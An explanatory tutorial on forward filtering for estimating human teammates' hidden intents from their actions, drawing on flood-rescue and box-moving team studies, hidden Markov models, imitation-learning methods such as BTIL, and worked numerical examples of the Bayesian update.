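# Forward filtering for estimating the hidden mental states of human team members from their observed actions

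## The problem: a visible task and hidden intentions

Forward filtering uses a stream of observations to estimate something hidden, revising the estimate as each new observation arrives. An observer watching a team, such as an automated coach, can see what the members do but not what they intend. It can use forward filtering to estimate each member's current intention from their actions.

The main example is a simulated flood rescue from *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023). A police officer and a firefighter have thirty time steps to rescue as many people as they can. One person waits at the city hall, two at a campsite and four in a mall. Either member can clear the city hall or the campsite alone. To reach the mall, they must repair one of its two broken bridges, which takes both members working at the same place.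 They have had no time to plan together, and each can see the other only at close range or at certain landmarks, so they may set off for different bridges, where neither can do anything useful alone.

The observer in this example sees the whole map. It knows where both members are, which bridges are still broken and how many people remain at each site, and it sees every move. It does not know either member's intent, which is where that member means to go next. The intent has four possible values here: the city hall, the campsite and the two bridges. A single move along a road often fits several of them.

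Team members' intents are misaligned when they do not fit together for the task, such as when two members are at two different bridges. Intents can differ without being misaligned. For example, if one member is heading for the city hall and the other for the campsite, they are dividing the work sensibly.

A second example is simpler in this respect. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) has two agents, Alice and Rob, carry boxes to a flag as quickly as possible. A box moves only if both of them lift it and walk in the same direction, so they waste time whenever Alice heads for the box at the top left and Rob for the one at the bottom left. Both can see everything. The 2023 version restricts each agent's view to its surroundings and puts a truck between them at the start, so it is hard for either to tell where the other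 is going. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave both tasks to human players, each paired with a robot teammate. Its box task has three boxes and a limit of 150 time steps, and the team's score is 150 minus the step at which it finishes. The order of the boxes doesn't matter as long as the human and robot agree on the next one, but they cannot discuss it.

When the two head for different boxes, they lack what researchers who study human teams call a *shared mental model*, a common understanding of the goals, the plan and the situation. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, cite aviation accidents and avoidable harm in surgery as consequences of lacking one. Training and debriefing help, but workload, interruptions and fatigue can still make members' understanding diverge during the task. Questionnaires and other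 common team assessments come too late to catch this, and members are badly placed to notice it themselves because each sees only part of what is going on.

### The task and its notation

The flood rescue is an instance of a standard mathematical model, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) introduces the model with the example of a team of robots emptying bins in an office building. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin needs several robots, and each robot has to act on its own sensor readings.

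In the model, the task is in some state s at every time step. In the flood rescue, s consists of the two members' locations, the condition of the bridges and the number of people still waiting. Each member i takes an action a_i, and the actions of all n members form the joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_n). The task then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. The whole team receives a single reward, which in the flood rescue is the number of people rescued. The process is decentralised because the members choose their actions separately, and partially observable because each member gets only limited information about s.

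The work on teams adds a variable to this model for each member, the mental state x_i. In both examples, x_i is an intent, the site or box that member i means to go to next. Where the time step matters, a superscript marks it, so x_i^t is the mental state of member i at step t. The observer sees s and a at every step but never sees x_i. Each member knows their own intent but may not know all of s.

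Most work on Dec-POMDPs is about how a team *should* act. An observer cannot rely on the best joint plan to predict what a team will do because, as Seo and colleagues point out in the flood paper, finding that plan takes too much computation for many practical problems, and people would not carry it out flawlessly. The observer needs a model of how these particular members behave, including their mistakes.

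### From one action to a hidden sequence

The conditional probability p(a | x) is the probability of action a if the intent is x. This is the direction in which behaviour is easy to describe: someone on the way to bridge 1 will probably take a road that leads there. The observer needs the opposite direction, the probability of the intent after seeing the action. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) = p(a | x) p(x) / p(a)

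Here p(x) is the probability of the intent before the action, and p(a) is the overall probability of the action, which is the sum of p(a | x) p(x) over all intents.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the observer knows the firefighter is heading for one of the two bridges and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The firefighter then takes the river road, which someone heading for bridge 1 would do with probability 0.6 and someone heading for bridge 2 with probability 0.4. The overall probability of the move is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the probability of bridge 1 rises to (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.6. The estimate shifts only a little because the move fits both intents almost equally well.

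Because people change their minds, applying Bayes' rule once is not enough. The observer also needs an assumption about how intents change over time. The usual assumption is the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current intent, earlier history does not affect what comes next. A firefighter who now intends to go to bridge 1 is then equally likely to switch whether they chose it a moment ago or ten steps ago. This simplification keeps the calculations manageable.

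A *hidden Markov model* consists of a hidden sequence with the Markov property and a visible sequence in which each observation depends only on the hidden value at that moment. For a team member, the hidden sequence is the series of intents and the visible one is the series of actions. Unlike in the textbook version, the probabilities here also vary with the task state. For example, a step north is evidence that a team member is heading for bridge 1 only if bridge 1 lies to the north.

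### Four questions about the same sequence

Suppose the firefighter keeps the same intent from one step to the next with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. On the second step, they turn off the river road towards bridge 2. Someone who intends to go to bridge 2 would make that turn with probability 0.9, and someone who intends to go to bridge 1 would make it with probability 0.1. With two bridges and two steps, there are four possible histories of the firefighter's intent.

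| Intent at step 1 | Intent at step 2 | Probability together with both actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 | 0.239 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 | 0.637 |

The last column shows each probability divided by the sum of the probabilities, 0.226. The calculation leaves out the probability of each new task state, which depends on the actions and not on the intents, so it would multiply every row by the same factor and cancel in the division.

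*Filtering* means estimating the current hidden value from everything observed so far. The two histories that end with bridge 2 have shares of 0.239 and 0.637, so the observer's probability that the firefighter currently intends to go to bridge 2 is about 0.88.

*Prediction* estimates the hidden state at a later step, for which there is no evidence yet. The firefighter may still switch, so the probability of bridge 2 at step 3 falls to 0.876 × 0.8 + 0.124 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

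*Smoothing* re-estimates the intention at an earlier step using what the observer saw afterwards. Lascarides also calls it "hindsight" in a University of Edinburgh lecture on temporal models. After the first move, the observer gave bridge 1 a probability of 0.6. After step 2, the probability that the firefighter intended bridge 1 at step 1 drops to 0.106 + 0.239, or about 0.35, because the later turn makes it more likely that bridge 2 was the destination all along.

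Another task, often called decoding, is to find the single most likely history as a whole. Here the answer is bridge 2 at both steps, with a share of 0.64. Choosing the most likely value separately at each step gives the same result here, but not always. Suppose the shares were 0.4 for bridge 1 throughout, 0.3 for bridge 2 throughout and 0.3 for bridge 2 followed by bridge 1. Taken separately, the best guesses would be bridge 2 for step 1 and bridge 1 for step 2. But that combination has a share of only 0.3, less than the 0.4 for bridge 1 throughout.

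Listing every history works for two steps and two bridges. With all four sites and thirty steps, one member has 4^30 possible histories, more than a billion billion. A forward filter avoids the list by computing each new distribution from only the previous distribution and the newest observation. The idea is much older than its use on teams. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, credit R. L. Stratonovich with pioneering the Bayesian approach to filtering in the 1950s and 1960s, beginning before Rudolf Kalman's 1960 article on the subject.

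### Why help during a task needs filtering

A coach who wants to intervene at step 12 has evidence only from the steps so far. Smoothing would better estimate the firefighter's intent at step 12, but only after later steps have happened, and by then the firefighter may be at the wrong bridge. The coach could compromise by waiting two or three steps before judging, but that is a long delay in a thirty-step task, and the intent may have changed in the meantime.

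Seo and colleagues give an example from heart surgery. Towards the end of the operation, the anaesthesiologist gives the patient protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin. Protamine has to be given gradually, over five to ten minutes, because some patients react to it dangerously. A trainee may wrongly believe that it is given all at once, like heparin, and a sterile drape keeps the surgeon from seeing the mistake. The trainee had this false belief in 155 of 300 simulated operations. The inference method always detected it from the complete record of an operation, which shows how fast the drug was given. That can help the team before its next operation, but it comes too late for this patient. When the surgeon asked for the drug, the method had only the trainee's earlier behaviour to go on, chiefly how often they had communicated. It still detected 119 of the 155 cases, but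 its accuracy over all 300 operations was only 66.3 percent. The simulation keeps the trainee's understanding fixed throughout, so the difference between the two results comes entirely from the amount of evidence available.

Filtering and smoothing give the same answer for the current step, because smoothing improves on filtering by using later evidence and there is none yet. In the *forward-backward algorithm*, the standard procedure for smoothing, the forward pass combines the evidence up to each step, and the backward pass computes how probable the later observations are given each possible hidden value. At the latest step, the backward pass contributes a factor of 1 for every value, which leaves the forward result unchanged.

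During a task, the 2023 flood system runs only a forward pass. Seo and colleagues also describe intent detection in Socratic, a closely related system, as a filtering problem, but they run the forward-backward algorithm on the observations recorded so far. Given the same behaviour model and observations, both methods give the same probabilities for the current intent. The backward pass is useful before the task, when researchers learn a behaviour model from finished recordings and want the best available estimate of the intent at every past step.

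## What counts as a mental state, and how it is linked to actions

The firefighter calculation needed three kinds of number: a probability of 0.5 for each bridge at the start, a probability of 0.8 that an intent lasts from one step to the next, and the probability of each move under each intent. A *behaviour model* supplies all three for one team member. Its usual form goes back to the Agent Markov Model, which Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, proposed for a single agent. Seo and Unhelkar extended it to teams in 2022. For member i it has four parts:

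- X_i is the finite set of mental states the member can be in.
- b_i(x_i) is the starting distribution, the probability of each mental state when the task begins.
- T_i(x_i' | x_i, s, a, s') is the transition rule, the probability that mental state x_i gives way to x_i' when the team takes joint action a and the task moves from state s to s'.
- π_i(a_i | s, x_i) is the policy, the probability that the member takes action a_i in task state s with mental state x_i.

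In the box-moving task, which Seo and Unhelkar call Movers, X_i has five possible values for Alice. She may want to pick up one of the three boxes, or to put down the one she is holding, either at the flag or back where it came from. If the observer knows nothing about her habits, b_i might give each of the three boxes a probability of 1/3.

The transition rule describes how Alice's intent changes. Once she and Rob have lifted a box, she will probably want to take it to the flag. If Rob walks towards a different box, she may give up on hers and follow him, so the rule depends on their joint action, not only on hers. At most other steps, she will probably keep her intent.

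The policy gives the probability of each of her six actions: a step in one of four directions, picking up or dropping a box, and doing nothing. If she wants the top-left box and stands to the right of it, a step left is likely. Rob's intent is not an input to her policy. She can react to his actions, because they change the task state and can change her intent, but not to a plan he has not yet acted on.

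The full transition rule is too large to store even for this small game. A 7 × 7 grid with three boxes has 38,988 task states, and a table with an entry for every combination of s, x_i, a, s' and x_i' would have 1.37 trillion entries, or about 5 tebibytes. Seo and Unhelkar therefore left out s', which reduces the table to about 35 million entries. Omitting s' loses little information when the old state and the joint action determine the next state.

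### Intents, beliefs, trust, skill and capability

The definition of x_i allows hidden features of a person other than intent, but each changes a different part of the model.

When the mental states are intents, X_i is a short list of sub-tasks. The transition rule has to allow frequent changes of intent, and visible events, such as the completion of a sub-task, trigger many of them.

To represent a *belief about a fact*, the model needs a set of possible versions of that fact. The trainee anaesthesiologist, for example, may believe that protamine goes in gradually or that it goes in all at once. The policy then describes what someone would do if their version were true, whether or not it is. The transition rule has to depend on what the member has seen or heard, since a false belief lasts until the person meets evidence against it. People also forget. *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search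 and Rescue Tasks*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, reports a study in which eight people searched a damaged office building in Minecraft while thinking aloud. The share of their remarks that might contain false beliefs, for example about which rooms they had already searched, rose from 17.0 percent in the first half of the task to 34.8 percent in the second. The building had 26 areas, so representing every combination of areas that a rescuer might believe they have searched takes 2^26 values, about 67 million.

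*Trust* in a teammate rarely determines an action by itself. It affects how someone pursues an intent, for example whether Alice waits at a box for Rob or goes to fetch him, so it needs its own hidden variable alongside the intent. *Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this kind, in which x is a list of several factors such as goals, beliefs, trust and workload. Its example is a pedestrian with a preferred bus stop and a preferred side of the road. Both preferences stay fixed, so the transition rule copies them from each step to the next. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible mental states, so five intents and three levels of trust make fifteen.

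*Skill* affects how reliably a member chooses good actions for a given intent. A beginner and an expert may want the same box, but the beginner takes more wrong turns. If the observer knows a member's skill level, it can include it in the policy. Otherwise, skill is another hidden factor that usually changes slowly or not at all.

*Capability* means what a team member is able to do, and it is hardly a mental state in the ordinary sense. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, put it into the rules of the task. If a partner lacks a capability that an action needs, the action does not change the task state. The probability of each new task state cancelled out in the firefighter table, but it no longer cancels when a capability is hidden, because the new state is then evidence about that capability. For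 example, if Alice tries to lift a box and it stays on the ground, that is evidence that she cannot lift it.

Capabilities also affect choices, since people tend to avoid what they know they cannot do. In the cooking game Overcooked, someone who never touches the plates may be unable to carry them or may prefer to leave them to a teammate. Tisnikar and colleagues estimate capabilities by simulating a joint plan for each of many possible sets of capabilities and keeping the sets whose plans resemble what the team did. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, the players often departed from the single plan simulated for each set. Comparing the recordings with several plans per set gave substantially better estimates.

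### Where the action probabilities come from

The policy is the hardest part to obtain. A developer can write it by hand. However, Unhelkar, Li and Shah point out that robot developers usually know enough to specify a task but only partly know how people will behave in it. Movers has nearly 200,000 combinations of task state and intent, so a handwritten policy has to be a general rule, such as stepping towards the target nine times out of ten. Such a rule can easily be wrong about what people do when something is in their way.

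A planner can fill in the details. The developer gives each intent x its own reward, for example for reaching the top-left box, and the planner computes an *action value* Q_x(s, a) for each action. This is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *softmax* turns these values into probabilities:

π_i(a | s, x) = exp(β Q_x(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q_x(s, a'))

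The sum runs over every action a' the member could take. Suppose there are three possible actions, with values 3, 2 and 1. With β = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, the best action has a probability of about 0.95, and with β = 0 all three are equally likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026), β measures how consistently a person chooses higher-valued actions, so it is one way to represent skill.

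*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also gives the softmax a theoretical justification, deriving it from a set of axioms, chiefly that the relative preference between two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. This assumption does not always describe people well. Suppose Alice has two equally good ways around an obstacle, left and right. The softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. If the left side has two lanes, each as good as the right side, the softmax gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3, so the probability of going left rises to 2/3. A person who picks a side first would still go left half the time.

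People also do not plan as far ahead as a planning algorithm can. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared a standard model, in which people weigh all future rewards, with one in which they look ahead a limited number of steps that depends on the situation. Both models learned their rewards from recordings. In a road-crossing game with 52 participants, the limited-foresight model's top-ranked action matched the person's action 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard model. In a driving game with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent.

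The third option is to learn the policy directly from recordings, without assuming that people plan. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares eight models of human players in a building game. Models that imitated recorded players predicted human actions well, although they built more slowly than people when they played alone. A version with memory of earlier events predicted better than one that used only the current state, which is evidence against a simple Markov policy. A hidden mental state can provide some of that memory, since an intent formed ten steps ago can still affect the next action. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), imitation works when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the recorded ones. Recordings of teams are seldom plentiful and do not show the mental states that the policy depends on.

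### Learning from partly labelled recordings

Seo and Unhelkar's 2022 method, *Bayesian Team Imitation Learner* (BTIL), learns policies and transition rules from a small set of recordings. Each recording contains the task states and actions, but only some are labeled with each member's mental state at every step.

When every recording has labels, BTIL learns mostly by counting how often the member took each action in each combination of task state and mental state. Most combinations appear rarely or never, so it starts from a *Dirichlet prior*, a probability distribution over possible lists of action probabilities. The prior works like a few imaginary observations added to the real ones. With the setting for Movers, and with the most probable list as the final estimate, each of the six actions starts with 0.2 of an observation. If Alice was in the same situation with the same intent three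 times, and moved up twice and left once, the estimates are 2.2/4.2 = 0.52 for up, 1.2/4.2 = 0.29 for left and 0.05 for each of the others. For a combination that never occurred, all six actions get 1/6. If a situation never occurred with any of Alice's possible intents, an observer using this policy would learn nothing about her intent from what she did there.

When some labels are missing, BTIL alternates between estimating the mental states and updating the model:

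1. It starts with initial guesses for the policies, the transition rules and the missing mental states.
2. It updates the policies and transition rules by counting. Where a label is missing, it uses fractional counts. If Alice stepped up at a moment when she wanted the top-left box with probability 0.7 and the bottom-left box with probability 0.3, the step adds 0.7 to one count and 0.3 to the other.
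3. It runs the forward-backward algorithm on every unlabelled recording, which gives new probabilities for the mental states at each step. These passes cover all combinations of the members' mental states together.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a measure of how well the model fits the data stops improving.

The labelled recordings contribute whole counts every time, which keeps each value of x_i tied to a particular box or destination. The procedure is a form of *mean-field variational inference*. It keeps the calculation manageable by treating the policies, the transition rules and the missing mental states as independent given the data, although they are not.

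Seo and Unhelkar first tested BTIL on simulated teams, whose true intents and policies they knew. The agents followed softmax policies. Error was the share of time steps at which the decoded intent differed from the true one. In Movers, when BTIL was given the true transition rule, training on 20 labelled recordings gave an error of 0.30 for Alice. This was no better than the 0.29 from a policy that made every action equally likely, presumably because the transition rule alone indicates when intents tend to change. Adding 180 unlabelled recordings cut the error to 0.15. When BTIL also had to learn the transition rule, adding the unlabelled recordings only reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.30, although the learned policy did move closer to the true one.

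### The study with human players

Seo and Unhelkar then recruited 33 people, each of whom played Alice with a robot as Rob. Besides Movers, they played Cleanup, which has a similar layout but replaces the boxes with rubbish bags that one player can carry alone, so the players should choose different bags. After practice rounds, Seo and Unhelkar collected 66 recordings of Movers and 99 of Cleanup.

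The researchers labeled the intents by having players report them during the game. The game paused and prompted players for their current destination whenever five steps had passed since the last prompt or a box or bag had changed state. Players could also open the prompt screen at any time. A red circle marked the chosen destination, and players could pick up or drop things only there, so they had a reason to keep it up to date. In Movers, the screen appeared about 15 times in an average game of 68 steps. The labels can lag behind a change of mind by a few steps, and the prompts may have led undecided players to settle on a destination.

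BTIL learned from two thirds of the recordings, and the researchers tested it on the rest. For Movers, that left 44 recordings with about 3,000 steps in total, enough to cover at most 1.5 percent of the combinations of task state and intent. This time BTIL also had to learn the transition rule.

| Training labels | Error in Movers | Error in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50 percent | 0.16 | 0.35 |
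| 20 percent | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| None (every action equally likely) | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With a fifth of the labels, or about nine labelled recordings of Movers, BTIL still identified the reported intent at 80 percent of the steps. Cleanup was harder, possibly because it has more than twice as many combinations to learn.

These results are for decoding in hindsight, in which the method searched for the most likely sequence of intents over a whole finished game. The study did not measure how accurate an online filter would have been during a game.

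### Later versions for larger tasks

BTIL's tables become unmanageable in large tasks and cannot represent continuous quantities such as exact positions. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) replaces them with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. IDIL models one person at a time. Like BTIL, it alternates between inferring intents and updating the model, but it uses only the most likely sequence of intents instead of fractional counts. It also runs the current model in a simulation and adjusts it until states, intents and actions occur about as often as in the recordings.

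IDIL identified 60 percent of the intents in the 66 human recordings of Movers, using a fifth of the labels and treating the robot as part of the environment. With the same share of labels, BTIL had an error of 0.20, which corresponds to identifying 80 percent. IDIL is more scalable but was less accurate on this small task.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) applied this approach to teams again with the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL). DTIL infers each member's intents separately, and it makes each member's policy and transition rule depend on what that member can see instead of on the whole task state. Both methods were tested on simulated teams, again in hindsight and with a fifth of the labels. In Movers, BTIL identified about 90 percent of intents and DTIL 78 percent. In the flood task, DTIL identified 61 percent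 of one member's intents and 57 percent of the other's, compared with 53 and 62 percent for BTIL.

DTIL was much better than BTIL at producing behaviour. When the learned models controlled the agents in Movers, DTIL averaged a score of −108 and BTIL −150, compared with −99 for the agents they were imitating. Seo and Unhelkar attribute BTIL's result to situations missing from the recordings, where its tables give no guidance. This weakness matters less if the goal is only to recognise intents, as long as the team stays in situations the recordings cover. Both newer methods still need a complete list of possible intents in advance.

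### Is x_i a claim about the mind?

We can read x_i either as a claim about what a person is thinking or as only a summary of past behaviour that helps predict what comes next.

There is a good case for the second reading. Swapping the names "top-left box" and "bottom-left box" everywhere in a model learned without labels does not change the probability it gives to any sequence of actions, so the actions alone cannot show which name is right. Li and colleagues make the broader point that many different accounts of a person's mental state can predict the same action, so good predictions do not show that the account is correct. For example, IDIL's model of the human players scored −68.2 in Movers, almost the same as the people's −67.6, but got 40 percent of their intents wrong. A standard imitation method with no mental states scored −65.6. Seo and Unhelkar's definition of x_i also includes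 the way someone chooses between equally good plans, which need not involve conscious thought.

The evidence for the first reading comes from sources other than the actions themselves. In the 33-person study, players reported where they were going, and BTIL correctly inferred most of those destinations in games whose labels it had not seen. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on how far ahead people seemed to plan correlated with anxiety and impulsivity in questionnaires. This is weaker support, because impulsive people may simply behave differently, and a summary of their behaviour would then show the correlation too.

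How an observer should interpret x_i depends on what it does with the estimate. A robot that only has to avoid bumping into Alice can treat x_i as a summary. A coach that tells Alice and Rob they are heading for different boxes makes a claim about what they intend, and that claim can be false even if the model predicts their next steps well. The coach's designers therefore need to test its estimates against something other than actions. In Movers, the destination screen made this possible.

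Such tests are harder for other mental states. Orlov-Savko and colleagues suggest using physical signals such as brain activity, pupil size and eyelid closure, which can indicate arousal or fatigue but do not reveal what someone believes about a drug or a searched room. Thinking aloud can reveal beliefs, but only roughly. Two researchers on Li and colleagues' team sorted the same recording into 27 categories and agreed 64.4 percent of the time, and the team judged the reports too incomplete to fully check a system's inferences.

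## The forward update for one team member

Once the observer has a behaviour model for a team member, whether a developer wrote it or BTIL learned it, each new estimate takes one short calculation. Let F(t, j) be the observer's probability that member i is in mental state j at step t. Then

F(t, j) ∝ Σ_k F(t−1, k) × π_i(a_i | s, k) × T_i(j | k, s, a, s')

On the right, s and a are the task state and joint action at step t−1, a_i is member i's part of that action, and s' is the task state at step t. The sum runs over every mental state k that the member could have been in at step t−1. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides the values for all the mental states by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The calculation starts from the initial distribution, F(0, j) = b_i(j). Seo and colleagues use this form of the update for the flood rescue.

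### Deriving the update from Bayes' rule

Let D be the task states up to s and all earlier joint actions, which is everything the observer had seen at step t−1 before the members acted. Its estimate at that point was F(t−1, k) = p(k | D). The observer then sees the joint action a and the new task state s'. The derivation first uses a and s' to revise the estimate for step t−1, then uses the revised estimate to compute the one for step t.

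1. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of the old mental state: p(k | D, a, s') = p(a, s' | k, D) × p(k | D) / p(a, s' | D). The only assumption is that X_i lists every mental state the member can be in.
2. The product rule splits p(a, s' | k, D) into p(a | k, D) × p(s' | k, D, a), the probability of the joint action and then of its result. This needs no assumption.
3. The result has probability T_s(s' | s, a), where T_s is the task's own transition rule. The assumption is that mental states affect the task only through what people do.
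4. Member i's own action has probability π_i(a_i | s, k). The assumption is that the current task state and mental state are all that matters for the choice, so earlier events have no further influence.
5. The teammates' actions, written a_−i, have probability p(a_−i | D) whatever k is. The assumption is that knowing member i's mental state would tell the observer nothing more about what the teammates are doing at that moment. For someone acting alone this is trivially true, but in a team it can fail.
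6. The mental state then changes from k to j with probability T_i(j | k, s, a, s'), which is the Markov property. Summing over k gives the probability of j.

Putting the pieces together gives

p(j | D, a, s') = [T_s(s' | s, a) × p(a_−i | D) / p(a, s' | D)] × Σ_k F(t−1, k) × π_i(a_i | s, k) × T_i(j | k, s, a, s')

The factor in square brackets does not depend on j or k, so it multiplies every mental state's total by the same number. Dividing by the sum cancels this factor and gives the update.

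At each step, the observer weights the old probability of each mental state by how likely the member's action was under that state. It then moves the probabilities forward with the transition rule, because the member's mental state may have changed since the action. It also normalises the probabilities by dividing them by their total. Normalising before or after the transition gives the same result.

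The assumptions in steps 4 and 6 are the most likely to be wrong about people. A firefighter who has just turned back from a dead end is unlikely to enter it again, even if their position and intent are the same as before. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, derive the same kind of filter for highway drivers, who may intend to keep their lane, move left or move right. Kılınç et al. expect both of their assumptions to hold only approximately. Their "intention" covers what the driver will do over the next few seconds, so what a car does now also depends on what it was doing before.

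### Why the task's own probabilities cancel

Discarding T_s loses no information about the team member's beliefs, because the observer sees the action, and the probability of each outcome given that action is the same whatever the team member believed. In the simulated heart operations, for example, giving all the protamine at once causes an adverse reaction with probability 0.8, while a gradual dose causes an allergic reaction with probability only 0.01. Once the observer has seen the trainee give everything at once, the probability of a reaction is 0.8 whichever belief led to that action, so seeing the reaction adds no evidence about the belief. The reaction would be strong evidence if the observer had not seen the dose.

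The cancellation saves work because the observer doesn't need to know how likely a bridge repair is to succeed or how often patients react to a drug. These probabilities don't cancel when the hidden variable directly affects the outcome, as a hidden capability does.

The new task state still affects the update because it is an input to T_i. If the firefighter reaches the campsite and finds nobody left to rescue, the transition rule moves probability from the campsite to the other sites. The observer uses the fact that the campsite is empty but ignores how probable that was.

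Any other factor that is the same for every mental state also cancels. Kılınç and colleagues use this to build a filter from an ordinary classifier. The classifier gives the probability of each intention given a single observation, but the filter needs the probability of the observation given each intention. Dividing the classifier's probability for each intention by that intention's frequency in the training data gives this second probability, up to an unknown factor that is the same for all three intentions. The same method would work for a classifier that predicts a team member's destination from a single move.

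### Two bridges, four steps

Suppose the firefighter is heading for one of the two bridges, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and changes target with probability 0.1 after each step. If the target is bridge 1, each step goes towards bridge 1 with probability 0.8 and towards bridge 2 with probability 0.2. If the target is bridge 2, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the task state because it does not change them.

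The firefighter first steps towards bridge 1. Weighting gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for bridge 1 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for bridge 2. The total is 0.55, so normalising gives bridge 1 a probability of 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727. The firefighter will be heading for bridge 1 at the next step if they already had that target and keep it, or if they had bridge 2 and switch. The probability of bridge 1 at the next step is therefore 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

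The firefighter then takes another step towards bridge 1 and two towards bridge 2. The table follows the probability of bridge 1.

| Step towards | Before the step | Weighted totals for bridges 1 and 2 | After normalising | Carried forward | Carried forward if the target never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 and 0.150 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Bridge 1 | 0.682 | 0.545 and 0.095 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.877 |
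| Bridge 2 | 0.781 | 0.156 and 0.153 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.670 |
| Bridge 2 | 0.504 | 0.101 and 0.347 | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.367 |

After the third step, the filter that allows switching gives the two bridges about equal probability, while the one that does not still gives bridge 1 twice the probability of bridge 2. Both give bridge 2 the higher probability at the end, because a step towards bridge 2 is slightly stronger evidence than a step towards bridge 1. A step towards bridge 2 is 3.5 times as likely when bridge 2 is the target as when bridge 1 is, and the corresponding ratio for a step towards bridge 1 is 2.7.

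The order of the steps matters only if the filter allows the target to change. The filter with a fixed target also gives 0.367 for the steps 2, 2, 1, 1. The filter with switching gives 0.61 for this order, compared with 0.28 for the original order, because it gives more weight to recent steps.

In this example, moving the estimate forward always makes it less certain. If the observer loses sight of the firefighter after the second step, it has no action to weight the estimate by and can only move it forward. The probability of bridge 1 then falls from 0.78 to 0.72 after one unseen step and to 0.53 after ten.

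### How the switching rate controls recovery

The difference between the filters grows with the length of the history. Suppose the firefighter takes ten steps towards bridge 1, then changes target and walks steadily towards bridge 2. The table shows how long each filter takes to detect the change.

| Assumed chance of switching per step | Probability of bridge 1 after ten steps towards it | Steps towards bridge 2 until it is the more probable target |
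|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1 |

If a filter rules out switches between mental states, new evidence must outweigh all the old evidence before the estimate changes. In a task of thirty steps, a delay of eight steps would leave a coach little time to help.

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) explains the pattern using *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Weighting becomes addition on this scale, so in the bridge example each step towards bridge 1 adds 0.98 and each step towards bridge 2 subtracts 1.25. If the chance of switching is H, moving the estimate forward shrinks the log odds. When the two targets are almost equally probable, about 1 − 2H of the log odds remains, or 80 percent for H = 0.1. When one target is much more probable, the log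 odds that remain cannot exceed log((1 − H)/H), which for H = 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.9, however long the firefighter has walked the same way. New evidence therefore has only a limited amount of old evidence to overcome. There is no limit when H = 0, and the history has no effect when H = 0.5.

A higher H helps the filter recover quickly after a real switch, but it also makes the filter more likely to infer a switch that didn't happen. A firefighter who is still heading for bridge 1 takes a step towards bridge 2 one time in five. With H = 0.3, a single such step is enough to switch the filter's estimate to bridge 2, while with H = 0.1 it takes at least two. The best setting is the rate at which people really switch, which the observer has to learn or guess. People can learn such rates, though imperfectly. Glaze and colleagues had participants judge which of two triangles on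 a screen had produced each of a series of stars. The source switched at a rate that the experimenters changed between blocks and never disclosed. The switching rates that best explained participants' choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones.

A constant switching rate is rarely realistic in team tasks. In the simulation by Seo and colleagues, rescuers normally kept their target with probability 1. A rescuer who saw a teammate at a bridge switched to that bridge with probability 0.1, and one who saw the teammate rescuing people at the site they were heading for picked a new target at random. A filter that uses these rules can keep its estimate while nothing relevant happens and revise it quickly when something does. But if a real person changes their mind for a reason the rules leave out, it adjusts as slowly as the filter with no switching.

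### Mental states that never change

If the mental state stays fixed throughout the task, T_i is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The sum over k then has only one term, and the update reduces to multiplication:

F(t, j) ∝ b_i(j) × π_i(a_i^0 | s^0, j) × π_i(a_i^1 | s^1, j) × ... × π_i(a_i^(t−1) | s^(t−1), j)

Each mental state's score is its starting probability times the probability of everything the member has done so far.

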